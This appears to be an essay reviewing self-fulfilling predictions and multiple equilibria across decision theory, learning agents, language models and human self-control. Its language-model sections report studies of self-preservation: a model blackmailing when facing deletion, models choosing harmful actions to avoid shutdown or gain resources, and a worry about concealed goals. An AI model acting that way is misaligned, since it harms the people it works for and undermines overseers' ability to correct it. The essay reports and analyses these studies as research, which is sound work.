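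Softmax learners can do better because they can mix actions. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The only strongly ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The researchers tried different rates of reducing exploration and ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each. The learners reliably found this mixture if exploration declined slowly enough.

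For other problems, slow learning isn't enough. In one with three actions, which Bell and colleagues call the Repellor Problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy gives each action equal probability, but a softmax learner near this policy tends to move away from it. They prove that its policy almost surely never converges. They also conjecture that learners never settle in a game of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between actions, in cycles that grew longer. These problems are small and artificial, and Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy. But the Repellor Problem shows that even when there is only one equilibrium, we can't assume a learner will end up there.

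### Agents that predict their own actions

A value-based learner needs no beliefs about what it will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory of idealised agents that do have such beliefs. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a whole "universe", which specifies both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. The agent therefore learns about the world from its own actions as well as its observations. It evaluates its actions as EDT recommends.

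The theory assumes that the agent gives some positive probability to the universe it actually lives in, including its own behaviour. This condition is called a *grain of truth*. The agent must also never rule out an action completely. Its predictions of itself and others then become accurate over time, and in repeated games a group of such agents approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. This equilibrium has two conditions:

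- Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions indicate.
- Each agent's beliefs correctly predict everything that actually happens.

The second condition doesn't cover what would happen if an agent took an action it never takes, so there can be many equilibria. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how the agents' priors determine which one they settle into. Two identical agents play with the payoffs from Spohn's example, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being drawn independently from some range of policies.

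As before, cooperating is better when it raises the probability that the other cooperates by more than one half. Here the size of that effect equals the agent's current probability that it faces a copy. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the range would have defected in every round so far. After an unbroken run of mutual defection, the probability of facing a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

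As a made-up example, suppose that agents start with a probability α of 0.3 that they face a copy, that half of the policies defect in the first round, and that 40% defect in both of the first two. The agents therefore defect at first. Their probability of facing a copy rises to 0.46 after one round and 0.52 after two, and from the third round on they always cooperate. But if a quarter of the policies would go on defecting forever, agents with α at or below 0.2 never become more than 50% confident that they face a copy. They defect forever, which is also an equilibrium.

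The paper argues that α should be large, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is only about half as long as that of one with two different agents, and simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. This is a reasonable argument for a prior, but it comes from outside the equilibrium concept, so the theory needs a separate account of where agents should start, as in Harper's criticism of Skyrms.

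The paper also describes a conventional agent that makes the same choices for a different reason. This agent suspects that its environment copies whatever it does, so it thinks cooperating will *cause* the other player to cooperate. It has a false picture of the game, but its predictions come true. So even watching an agent for a long time may not reveal how it thinks its action is connected to the outcome.

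When agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, any combination of deterministic policies, in any environment, is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. It is enough for each agent to believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous, because it then never departs and so never tests the belief. A stricter concept, the *embedded equilibrium*, requires the agents to share a way of judging actions they don't take, but there can still be more than one. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the agents share the assumption that they act alike, and mutual defection is one if they share the assumption that they act independently.

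*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth and colleagues, uses reflective oracles to give players consistent beliefs about one another. The players approach a Nash equilibrium, so their choices in a given round must be independent. Players who know the game they are repeating can reach an equilibrium through ordinary Bayesian learning. Those who don't know the game use *Thompson sampling*, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it. This makes them explore, which helps correct mistaken fears about untried actions. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which one the players reach when a game has several, as in Ann and Bob's choice of restaurant.

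Self-prediction can also fail before an agent reaches any equilibrium. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, favours simple ones and plans for the most reward. Joint AIXI isn't computable in the way its hypotheses are, so its own behaviour may match none of them. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, it fails to learn an environment that repeats each action back. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. A standard adjustment to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment.

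### Language models as self-predictors

Large language models are closer to these agents than value-based learners are. Developers first train them to predict text one small piece, or token, at a time. To generate text, a model chooses each token according to its predictions, then uses that token as part of the input for the next. If software carries out the model's instructions, the model's predictions about what an AI system would write next also determine what the model does.

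*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues from this that models have no underlying reward or utility function, and that their outputs are claims about which world is most consistent with what they have seen. Like Demski, it treats an action as a self-fulfilling belief, and it defines a goal as something the predictor thinks probable but dependent on its actions. "The sun will rise" is probable but isn't a goal, because it doesn't depend on the predictor's actions. The post also argues that models have reason to represent themselves, because later training rewards them for satisfying users, which requires modelling what users expect of them.

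Evidence that a model behaves as texts or prompts describe AI systems could have at least three explanations:

- *Imitation*: the model continues a familiar kind of text, and would write the lines of any other character in the same way.
- *Self-inference*: the model treats information about AI systems as evidence of what it is like itself, and acts on that conclusion.
- *Feedback loop*: the model's prediction of its own action makes the action more likely, and the action then supports the prediction.

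Imitation, self-inference and feedback loops can occur together, but only a feedback loop could give a model several self-fulfilling equilibria. With imitation or self-inference, the model's behaviour could simply reflect the content of the text or prompt.

The post's main example is a study of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The model often recognised that a test scenario was artificial and still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time. It was more likely to behave unethically if it took the scenario for a puzzle or simulation than if it suspected a trap. In one case, it described the situation in its written reasoning as a safety test in which an AI facing deletion has material for blackmail, and added, "This perfectly fits the scenario." The post argues that if the model had a stable preference about blackmail, its behaviour would not vary so much with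 its interpretation of the setting.

This is suggestive, but a model with a stable preference for doing what its testers want would vary in the same way. The quoted reasoning fits imitation best, since the model appears to be completing a familiar story. The researchers also later used another model to sort the transcripts by interpretation. Because they didn't assign interpretations at random, the comparison can't show that the interpretation caused the behaviour or distinguish imitation from self-inference or a feedback loop.

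### Training on stories about AI

In a more controlled study, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on different text, using about 550 billion tokens for each. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, along with documents that portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. For one version, these documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they showed AI systems behaving well.

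Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. The harmful action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. They based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar sources, and wrote the synthetic documents to match these. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no documents to match those. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any further training.

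| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to scenarios the stories didn't cover, while adding stories about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not carry over. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, but the drop from 40% to 6% is too large to be explained by the wording of the questions, which they varied in eight ways.

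They then trained all four models further on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit remained when they added the stories only at the end of the original training, which took about a tenth as much synthetic text. Adding the stories lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

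Tice and colleagues call these results evidence of "self-fulfilling" alignment and misalignment. The experiment shows that text about AI can change what a model later chooses, and the results on scenarios without matching documents make it unlikely that the model only memorised particular answers. But a broader kind of imitation would produce the same results. Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. A model could learn that AI assistants in stories behave well and continue the pattern, without concluding anything about itself.

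Researchers could separate imitation from self-inference by asking the same model to predict how other AI systems behave, and checking whether text about systems unlike itself changes only those predictions. They could also train a model on documents in which people, not AI systems, make the same good choices. If that worked equally well, the model would probably have learned which choices are good rather than what AI systems are like.

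The design can't detect a feedback loop, because each scenario requires a single choice and nothing the model does changes its later predictions. The rates of 9% and 51% come from models trained on different texts, so they aren't two equilibria of one process. After the additional training, the model that had seen more bad behaviour chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text, which a simple self-fulfilling account does not easily explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make such behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added the bad examples late in the original training, some of the harm persisted.

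A larger loop could arise if reports of how AI systems behave became training text for their successors. This would be a case of performative prediction, since each generation of models would change the data for the next. To find out whether such a process has several equilibria, researchers would have to train two lines of successive models on their predecessors' behaviour, one starting from good examples and the other from bad, and see whether the two lines kept behaving differently. Tice and colleagues measured one step of such a process, using text they had chosen themselves.

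### Changing the identity in the prompt

The paper "The Artificial Self" describes an experiment that changed the description of a model but not its training. According to the post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, the model works as an assistant inside an organisation and has a goal to pursue. It must choose between taking a harmful action and being shut down, which would end its work on the goal. The researchers varied both the goal and the identity that the opening instructions gave the model. Changing the identity affected the model's choices about as much as changing the goal's content, though the post gives no figures for either effect.

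The post takes this as support for its view that a self-predictor's goals depend on what it thinks it is. Since the model was the same throughout, differences in training can't explain the result. But telling a model what it is can change its behavior through imitation as easily as through self-inference. An actor given a new part also behaves differently, without forming any new opinion about themselves. One way to separate the two explanations would be to give the model good evidence that the assigned identity is false. The identity's effect should then weaken if it comes from self-inference, but could persist if the model is playing a part.

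The same paper asked models which descriptions of themselves they preferred. GPT-5.2 preferred to be described as a mechanical process or tool, whereas Claude models preferred to be described as an agent with coherent intentions. The post suggests that OpenAI's training may have taught GPT models to play down their own abilities, and warns that this could be an early step towards concealing goals. A stated preference is weak evidence for that, because the model might just be repeating a style of answer that its training rewarded. The ratings also don't show whether the model uses the preferred description to predict its own actions.

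A feedback loop could arise when the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. If it writes early on that it will probably refuse, that sentence becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Varying the model's identity at the start doesn't isolate this effect, because the identity could influence the prediction and the action separately. Researchers could instead replace the written prediction partway through, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model's action follows the new prediction. If it did, they could repeat the test with different predicted probabilities of complying. The results would be evidence of two stable equilibria, like those in the matching-predictor problem, if the model usually refused below some threshold and usually complied above it, and if its later self-predictions moved further in the same direction.

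## People who read their own character from their choices

A dieter who turns down a dessert barely affects their weight, but they learn something about whether they can keep to the diet. If they eat the dessert, they may decide the diet has failed and stop trying. Psychologists and economists have built several models of people who learn about themselves from their own choices or plan around what they expect to choose. Only some of these models have more than one equilibrium.

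### Ainslie's account of willpower

The psychiatrist George Ainslie starts from evidence that people and animals discount delayed rewards *hyperbolically*. In the simplest version, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of A / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and slowly after that, so a small reward close at hand can briefly look better than a larger, later one.

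Suppose k is 1, giving in to a temptation is worth 6 now, and resisting is worth 11 tomorrow. Resisting has a present value of 5.5, so the person gives in. Now suppose the same choice will come up again in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. Resisting all five times has a present value of 7.52, compared with 7.17 for giving in all five times. Someone choosing once for the whole series would therefore resist.

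However, giving in today and resisting the other four times is worth even more, at 8.02, so the person has a reason to resist today only if today's choice affects the later ones. Ainslie, in *Recursive Self-Prediction*, proposes that people come to see similar choices as moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their own future selves. Each choice then becomes a test case, and the fear of failing it supplies the extra motivation that people experience as willpower. In the example, the four later occasions are worth 2.02 if the person resists every time and 1.17 if they never do. Resisting today is worth 0.5 less than giving in, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 59 percentage points more likely to resist on all four later occasions rather than none.

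Expecting to keep a resolution can therefore help a person keep it, because breaking it would mean losing a valuable prospect. Someone who expects to fail has little reason to try. Ainslie accepts that, in such cases, incentives alone don't determine what a person will choose.

A thought experiment by Ainslie's co-author Monterosso shows that the forecast must also remain open to revision, because confidence in one's self-control helps only if a lapse would destroy it. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse a cigarette today. She would also have no reason to refuse it if the angel instead told her that she would never smoke after today.

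If a lapse lowers the smoker's confidence tomorrow, and her lower confidence makes her smoke, today's cigarette helps cause tomorrow's. A causal theorist can count that effect. The matching-predictor problem has no such effect, because the agent's choice can't change the forecast. Ainslie (2021), in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, reports that some of his 26 commentators thought models other than his could predict the same behaviour, for instance by treating delay as risk.

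### Choosing for the sake of good news

People may also care about what a choice reveals even if it has no later effects. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, model a person who is unsure of some disposition θ, such as generosity or a weakness for drink. The person's "gut" responds to θ, but they can't discover it by introspection, so they learn about it from what they choose. Their total utility from choosing x is

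u(x, θ) + λ × Σ V(θ) × [f(θ | x) − f(θ)].

The first term is the ordinary value of the outcome. In the second, f(θ) is the person's self-image before the choice, f(θ | x) is their self-image after it, and V(θ) is how pleased they would be to learn that their disposition was θ. The weight λ measures how much they care about this news.

Prelec and Bodner's example is Tom, who is tempted by a casual sexual encounter and would hate to be the kind of man who enjoys them. His temptation is the sum of a lasting inclination and the chemistry of the occasion. Each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and he can't tell how much each contributes. Suppose the encounter's drawbacks amount to 0.5 and λ is 1. If Tom didn't care about his self-image, he would indulge whenever his temptation exceeded 0.5, which happens 87.5% of the time.

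Because he cares, he needs a stronger temptation to indulge. Suppose he indulges only above 0.84. Abstaining then implies an average inclination of 0.28, and indulging implies 0.62. The difference, 0.34, equals the extra temptation he requires, so the threshold is self-consistent. He now indulges about 65% of the time.

Tom's estimate of his inclination still averages 0.5, because he allows for his wish to look good to himself. If he ignored that motive when interpreting his actions, his estimate would average 0.40, which is too flattering. Prelec and Bodner think that ignoring the motive may be closer to how people behave.

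In this example, 0.84 is the only self-consistent threshold, so learning about oneself from one's choices doesn't have to produce several equilibria. High expectations don't improve Tom's view of himself, because the more certain he is to abstain, the less credit he gets for abstaining and the worse a lapse looks. Prelec and Bodner contrast him with Harry, who cares only about how often he will indulge in future. For Harry, a high threshold makes either choice more reassuring, because even after a lapse he is likely to indulge only rarely.

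### Personal rules and excuses

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, model people who want a good self-image and whose self-image affects their later behaviour. These people discover whether their willpower is strong or weak only when they are tempted. They can't accurately recall the feeling afterwards, so they judge their willpower by what they remember doing. If their confidence drops too low, they won't try to resist next time. A weak-willed person may therefore resist today to protect their confidence.

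If resisting is always equally hard and a remembered lapse never raises confidence, this model has one equilibrium. Several become possible when some days are harder than others, because a lapse may then have an excuse. Suppose someone is 70% confident that they have strong willpower, and will keep trying only if their confidence stays above 50%. On a hard day, a weak-willed person always gives in. What a strong-willed person does can depend on which rule they expect to judge themselves by:

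- *No excuses*: any lapse counts as proof of weakness. A strong-willed person therefore resists even on hard days, so only the weak-willed lapse and the rule judges them correctly.
- *Excuses allowed*: a lapse on a hard day doesn't count. A strong-willed person therefore gives in too, so the lapse reveals nothing and confidence correctly stays at 70%.

If a person starts with 40% confidence, only the strict rule is an equilibrium. An excused lapse would leave their confidence at 40%, which is too low for them to try again, so a strong-willed person has to prove their strength by not lapsing.

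The full model can have up to three equilibria. Where both rules are possible, the lenient one is better for both strong-willed and weak-willed people, provided that some self-control is better than none. The strict rule can make a person resist even when giving in would be better, and Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this happens to misers and workaholics. They identify the best equilibrium but call themselves "agnostic about people's ability to coordinate their present and future selves" on it.

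Forcing someone to behave well may not help them reach a better equilibrium. A child whose parents prevent every lapse learns nothing about their own willpower. If the child's confidence started low, it will still be low when the parents stop, and the child may not try to exercise self-control.

### Expecting to buy

An expectation can also change how an outcome feels. In Kőszegi and Rabin's *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A *personal equilibrium* is a plan that a person would want to carry out if they had expected to carry it out.

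Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a shopper considering a pair of shoes. Suppose that the shoes are worth $100 to her and cost $80, that a gain adds its full value to her satisfaction, and that a loss subtracts twice its value.

| | She expected to buy | She expected not to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 100 − 80 = 20 | 100 − 80 + 100 − 160 = −40 |
| Don't buy | 80 − 200 = −120 | 0 |

If she expected to buy, going home without the shoes feels like losing them, and keeping the $80 doesn't make up for it. If she expected not to buy, paying feels like losing $80, which outweighs the pleasure of gaining the shoes. Buying and not buying are therefore both personal equilibria, and with these weights they both remain so at any price between about $67 and $150.

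There is also an unstable equilibrium in between. If she expected to buy with probability q, buying is better than not buying by 180q − 40, so she is indifferent when q is 2/9, or about 22%.

Kőszegi and Rabin propose choosing the *preferred personal equilibrium*, the one with the highest expected utility. At $80 the shopper should plan to buy, since buying is worth 20 and not buying is worth 0. At $120 both plans are again self-consistent, but buying is worth −20, so she should plan not to buy. The rule resembles FixDT's choice of the best fixed point, and it considers only plans the person would carry out. For example, suppose the shoes will be either free or $50, with equal probability. The only personal equilibrium is to buy at either price. If losses weighed more than seven times as much as gains, the shopper would be better off planning never to buy, but she wouldn't keep to that plan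 if the shoes were free.

Kőszegi and Rabin justify the rule by assuming that a person is free to make any plan she will carry out. But people may be unable to choose what they expect. A shopper who has never bought expensive shoes may go on expecting not to buy them, even after working out that she would be happier if she expected to. The standard also comes from expectations she held before the decision, so she can't change it once she is in the shop.

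A defender can reply that the better plan is at least credible, since the shopper would carry it out if she came to expect it. That shows she could keep the expectation, but not that she could acquire it. But her starting point may matter less than in the matching-predictor problem. If her expectation drifted towards whichever option currently looked better, as in Skyrms's model, a shopper who started out thinking she had a 50% chance of buying would buy the shoes if they cost less than $100 and not if they cost more, which is the preferred equilibrium in each case. A shopper who started at 10% would still fail to buy the $80 shoes.

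The lecture notes *Reference Dependence* describe a variant of the theory, *choice-acclimating* personal equilibrium, that removes the problem by assumption. In this variant, whatever a person chooses immediately becomes the standard for judging it, so the shopper compares 20 with 0 and buys. This assumption is plausible if she commits to her choice long before she gets the shoes, but less so if she decides at the till. *Attention and Reference Dependence* raises the opposite worry, that a personal equilibrium may not exist. Kőszegi and Rabin's existence result requires the available options to form a convex and compact set, which they do if, for example, a person can randomise among a finite number of them.

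### The cold-water experiment

The best-known evidence that people choose acts for what those acts reveal about them comes from Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984). They asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The students then heard a lecture about an inborn heart condition that shortens life. Half were told that people with the condition tolerate cold better after exercise, and half that they tolerate it worse. After about a minute of hard exercise, the students repeated the test.

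As Prelec and Bodner recount, the vast majority changed their tolerance in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. Keeping an arm in the water can't repair an inborn defect, so the students were acting as if good evidence were worth producing for its own sake. But as defenders of metatickles point out, a student who knew they were holding out only to get a good result would have no reason to trust it. Most students apparently avoided this conclusion. According to the popular psychology site Exploring Your Mind, 29 of the 38 denied the information had influenced them, and 60% of those 29 believed their hearts were healthy. The Stanford University News Service reports that the researchers took such denials as evidence of self-deception.

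Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, proposed that people deceive themselves like this by treating something they did on purpose as something they merely observed, which is easier when the situation is imprecise. They tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task and concluded that vagueness is necessary. This suggests that self-signalling often depends on people not fully understanding the loop they are in, unlike the agent in the matching-predictor problem.

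### Tests of willpower and expectations

An earlier experiment by Bodner on charitable pledges fits the self-signalling formula. Participants promised to give if called upon and were told how likely that was. Those who thought they weren't altruistic enough were relatively more generous when they were unlikely to be called upon, as if they were pledging to raise their self-esteem with little risk of having to give.

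Kirby and Guastello (2001), whose study Bénabou and Tirole describe, tested Ainslie's idea more directly. For each participant, they found two payments such that the person preferred the smaller one today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. They then told each person that the same choice would come up four more times, ten days apart, and that they could choose differently each time.

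| What participants learned about the series | Share who switched to the larger payment |
|---|---|
| They could choose freely each time | 33% |
| They could choose freely, but today's choice was the best indication of later ones | 46% |
| One choice would apply to all five occasions | 84% |

The 33% is statistically significant, and it shows that just thinking about future choices can make people more patient. The increase to 46%, which bears most directly on self-prediction, could be due to chance. In 2019 Yaouanq and Schwardmann tested whether people foresee such links. They had 200 adults perform boring tasks a week apart and asked in advance how the first session would change their predictions for the second. The participants showed little awareness that it would. But they had not made any resolutions, so the study may not have involved willpower in Ainslie's sense.

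The evidence about expectations is more indirect. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a field experiment by John List, in which inexperienced sports card traders were reluctant to part with a card they had just received, while experienced traders showed a much smaller and statistically insignificant reluctance. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that experienced traders expect to part with their cards, so doing so doesn't feel like a loss. But List didn't assign experience at random, and traders may learn other things from experience that make them less reluctant.

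Failed replications of related work are a reason for caution. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to replicate the classic finding that people who agree to argue against their own view move towards the view they argued for. Some psychologists had explained the original finding by saying that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated a well-known study of self-control and found that imposing evenly spaced deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. Neither replication tested self-signalling itself, but the evidence for that effect comes largely from 38 students, so it needs large replications too.

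These experiments show at most that self-inference or expectations affect choice, not that one person can have several equilibria. Quattrone and Tversky changed what a long immersion meant, and Kirby and Guastello changed what participants knew about later choices. Each change created a new situation that may have had only one equilibrium, and participants may have been moving to it.

Studies of smokers by Dar and colleagues come closer, because they compare the same people in two states. Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath felt no urge to smoke then, despite strong urges on other days, and flight attendants who never smoke on board felt no urge during flights. Being sure of abstaining seems to make abstaining easy. But religious law and airline rules also change the consequences of smoking, so each situation may again have only one equilibrium. To find two equilibria in one situation,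 researchers would have to raise or lower a person's expectation of abstaining without changing the incentives, then check whether each expectation kept confirming itself after they stopped intervening.

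## What should decide between several equilibria

An agent that is certain it will do B in the matching-predictor problem has a good causal argument for doing B, but the argument depends on that expectation. An agent that is certain it will do A has an equally good argument for A. Hare and Hedden ask whether a theory of rational choice should allow this. They are concerned with what people ought to do given their beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. In this sense, a hungry guest ought to eat delicious-looking canapés that nobody knows carry botulism. Beliefs about the food clearly affect what the guest ought to do, but it is less clear that beliefs about one's own upcoming choice should too. Hare describes their paper as really an argument against theories on which beliefs about one's own choice do matter. The objection is that such theories let someone justify a poor act by saying that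 they expected to do it.

### The three crates

In Hare and Hedden's main case, a perfect predictor has filled three crates according to which one it expects the agent to take. The exact amounts don't matter as long as they fit this pattern.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take B | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take C | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

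A CDT agent that knows it will choose rationally can rule out taking A, because B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. The predictor is never wrong, so the agent can also rule out a forecast of A. Of the two crates left, C never pays less than B and pays more if the forecast was B, so the agent rules out B as well. It takes C and gets nothing, while anyone who takes A gets a million dollars.

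Causal theorists usually answer that comparing two groups' average winnings is a fair test of their choices only if both groups had the same opportunities, apart from any differences their choices made. The opportunities differ here, since people who take A find a full crate and people who take C face three empty ones. Hare and Hedden think this answer is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can at least say that they got $1,000 more than they would have by taking one box, but someone who takes C gains nothing by it, since every crate is empty.

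But a causal theorist can defend taking C without showing that the agent gains by it, because if all the crates are empty, C is no worse than the alternatives. To call the choice irrational, a critic must assume that it makes a difference to what is in the crates, in the sense of "difference" that the two sides dispute. This defence is sound once the agent believes that the crates are empty, but it is still odd that the agent's only reason for believing this is that it expects to take C.

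The crates problem also doesn't test how to select among equilibria, because it has only one. Someone sure of taking A would prefer B, and someone sure of taking B would prefer C, so only C is ratifiable. Even a rule that picked the best equilibrium would select C. In the matching-predictor problem, by contrast, the better-paying act is an equilibrium, and CDT would recommend it to an agent who expected to take it. The complaint is therefore harder to answer there.

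### Selection rules for the matching predictor

In Skyrms's model, the starting credence determines which equilibrium the agent reaches, and even odds lead to B. A different rule is to pick the equilibrium with the best payoff. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) describes a version called *V-ratificationism*, in which the agent chooses the ratifiable act with the highest evidential value, if any act is ratifiable. This rule selects A, by 90 to 59, but still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem because one-boxing isn't ratifiable there. Kőszegi and Rabin's preferred personal equilibrium has the same structure.

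One could also pick the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction, because more starting credences lead to it. If every starting credence counts equally, B's basin covers about 56% of them and A's about 44%.

Gallow avoided Homs in the Dionysos case by using *MaxRat*, a rule that compares how much better each act would look once chosen. *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* illustrates the rule with Amelia, who must take one of two envelopes. Her fairy godfather put $1 in the first if he predicted she would take it, or $2 in the second if he predicted she would take that one, and left the other empty. Once chosen, the first envelope would look better by $1 and the second by $2, so by this rule Amelia should take the second even if she is nearly sure that she will take the first.

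MaxRat picks the higher-payoff option for Amelia, but it doesn't do so in the matching-predictor problem, where an agent that expects A would still get 51 by doing B.

| Selection rule | Comparison of A with B | Act selected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | Above or below 0.557 | B from even odds |
| Best payoff | 90 against 59 | A |
| Larger basin | 44% against 56% | B |
| MaxRat | 39 against 49 | B |
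| Any equilibrium | None | Either |

Three of these rules favour B, but they don't provide three independent reasons for it. The causal advantage of A over B rises linearly with the agent's credence in A, from −49 at credence 0 to 39 at credence 1. Because 49 is larger than 39, the advantage is still negative at credence 1/2, so even odds lead to B. The advantage reaches zero only at a higher credence, so B has the larger basin. The rules agree in the same way in any problem with two self-reinforcing acts if the probabilities of the forecasts given each act stay fixed.

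None of the rules that select B would change its answer if the predictor became more accurate. With a perfect predictor, A would pay a certain 100 and B a certain 60, yet even odds would still favour B by 55 to 50, and MaxRat would still favour it by 60 to 50. The best-payoff rule selects A whenever the predictor is right more than five times in nine. Since A also passes the causal theorist's own test, choosing a certain 60 over a certain 100 is hard to justify by the causal principle that accuracy shouldn't matter because the agent doesn't influence the forecast.

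### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists face a similar conflict when two people must coordinate. In 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among Nash equilibria. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it gives every player more. In a game with two players and two acts each, one equilibrium *risk-dominates* another if the product of what each player would lose by departing alone is larger for the first than for the second.

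Suppose two people play the matching-predictor problem against each other, so that each person's payoff depends on the other's act instead of a forecast. Both get 100 if they both do A and 60 if they both do B, so A payoff-dominates B. A player who switches alone from A to B gets 50 instead of 100, a loss of 50. A player who switches alone from B to A gets 0 instead of 60, a loss of 60. The product of the two players' losses is 50 × 50 = 2,500 for leaving A and 60 × 60 = 3,600 for leaving B, so B risk-dominates A. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant act is also the best reply to someone who is equally likely to do either. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the two criteria disagreed.

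Risk dominance makes sense between strangers, because each may worry that the other will play safe, and deciding to do A doesn't reduce that worry. There is less reason to worry when the other "player" is a forecast of one's own act, since an agent that does A meets a forecast of B only 10% of the time. The even odds that make A look risky reflect the agent's uncertainty about what it will do, not how often the predictor is wrong.

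A small change to the problem separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time if the agent does A but only 70% of the time if it does B. The payoffs are unchanged, so risk dominance still selects B. But an agent that thinks it is equally likely to do A or B now assigns probability 0.6 to a forecast of A, which makes A worth 60 and B worth 54. A criterion based only on payoffs doesn't account for what the agent knows about how the forecast depends on its act.

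Risk dominance is more reasonable if the agent has evidence about the forecast that doesn't come from its own act. For example, the predictor might have relied on an old psychological profile that the agent hasn't seen. The forecast is then more like another person's independent choice, and playing safe can be sensible.

### Permitting any equilibrium

*Permissivism* here is the view that an agent may end at any of its equilibria. It is appealing because each equilibrium is internally coherent. Someone who drives on the left where everyone else does isn't making a mistake, even if another convention would have worked as well.

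Permissivism allows more choices than Joyce's view, on which the starting credence and the evidence determine where deliberation ends. One argument for a limited form of permissivism uses a principle that Spencer defends, called *Knowingly*: you may choose an option if you know that you will choose it and that it is better than every other. Suppose Amelia knows that she will take the $1 envelope and that the prediction was accurate. She then knows that the other envelope is empty, so she may take the $1. MaxRat forbids this, which is why Spencer rejects it.

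Gallow replies that CDT and Spencer's own theory violate the principle too. Suppose Casey's godmother has predicted which of two envelopes he will take. The first contains $1 if she predicted that he would take it, and the second contains $100 if she predicted that he would take that one. Casey knows that he will take the first and that she predicted correctly. His credence that he will take it is 99%, which Gallow thinks is enough for knowledge when the belief is true and well supported. The first envelope is then worth 0.99 × $1 = $0.99 to Casey, and the second is worth 0.01 × $100 = $1. CDT therefore tells him to take the second, although he knows that the first contains more. Gallow compares this to buying insurance that you know you won't need. You can know something and still have a small chance of being wrong, and that chance can outweigh what you know if the possible gain or loss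 is large.

This removes much of the support that the principle could give permissivism. The principle also doesn't fit the matching predictor well, since that predictor is wrong 10% of the time. An agent that is sure of doing B can't be sure that B is better, because the forecast may have been A, in which case A would pay 100 and B only 50.

The driving analogy is also limited, because left and right are about equally good, whereas A yields 31 more than B on average. Permissivism can explain why an agent that has settled on B isn't incoherent, but it doesn't help an agent that hasn't yet settled choose between A and B.

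### Where a starting credence comes from

If the starting credence is to decide between equilibria, it needs its own justification. The simplest is symmetry, which says that an agent with no reason to expect either act more than the other should give them equal probability. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* gives an example that makes this hard to defend. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has predicted either that you will take one of two identical boxes, F and F*, or that you will take a third box, G. If the prediction was F or F*, both of those boxes contain $50 and G is empty. If the prediction was G, G contains $60 and the others are empty.

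If you give each box a probability of one third, F is worth 30 and G is worth 24. If someone removes F*, a duplicate of F, and you give the remaining boxes equal probability, F is worth 25 and G is worth 30, so CDT's recommendation changes from F to G.

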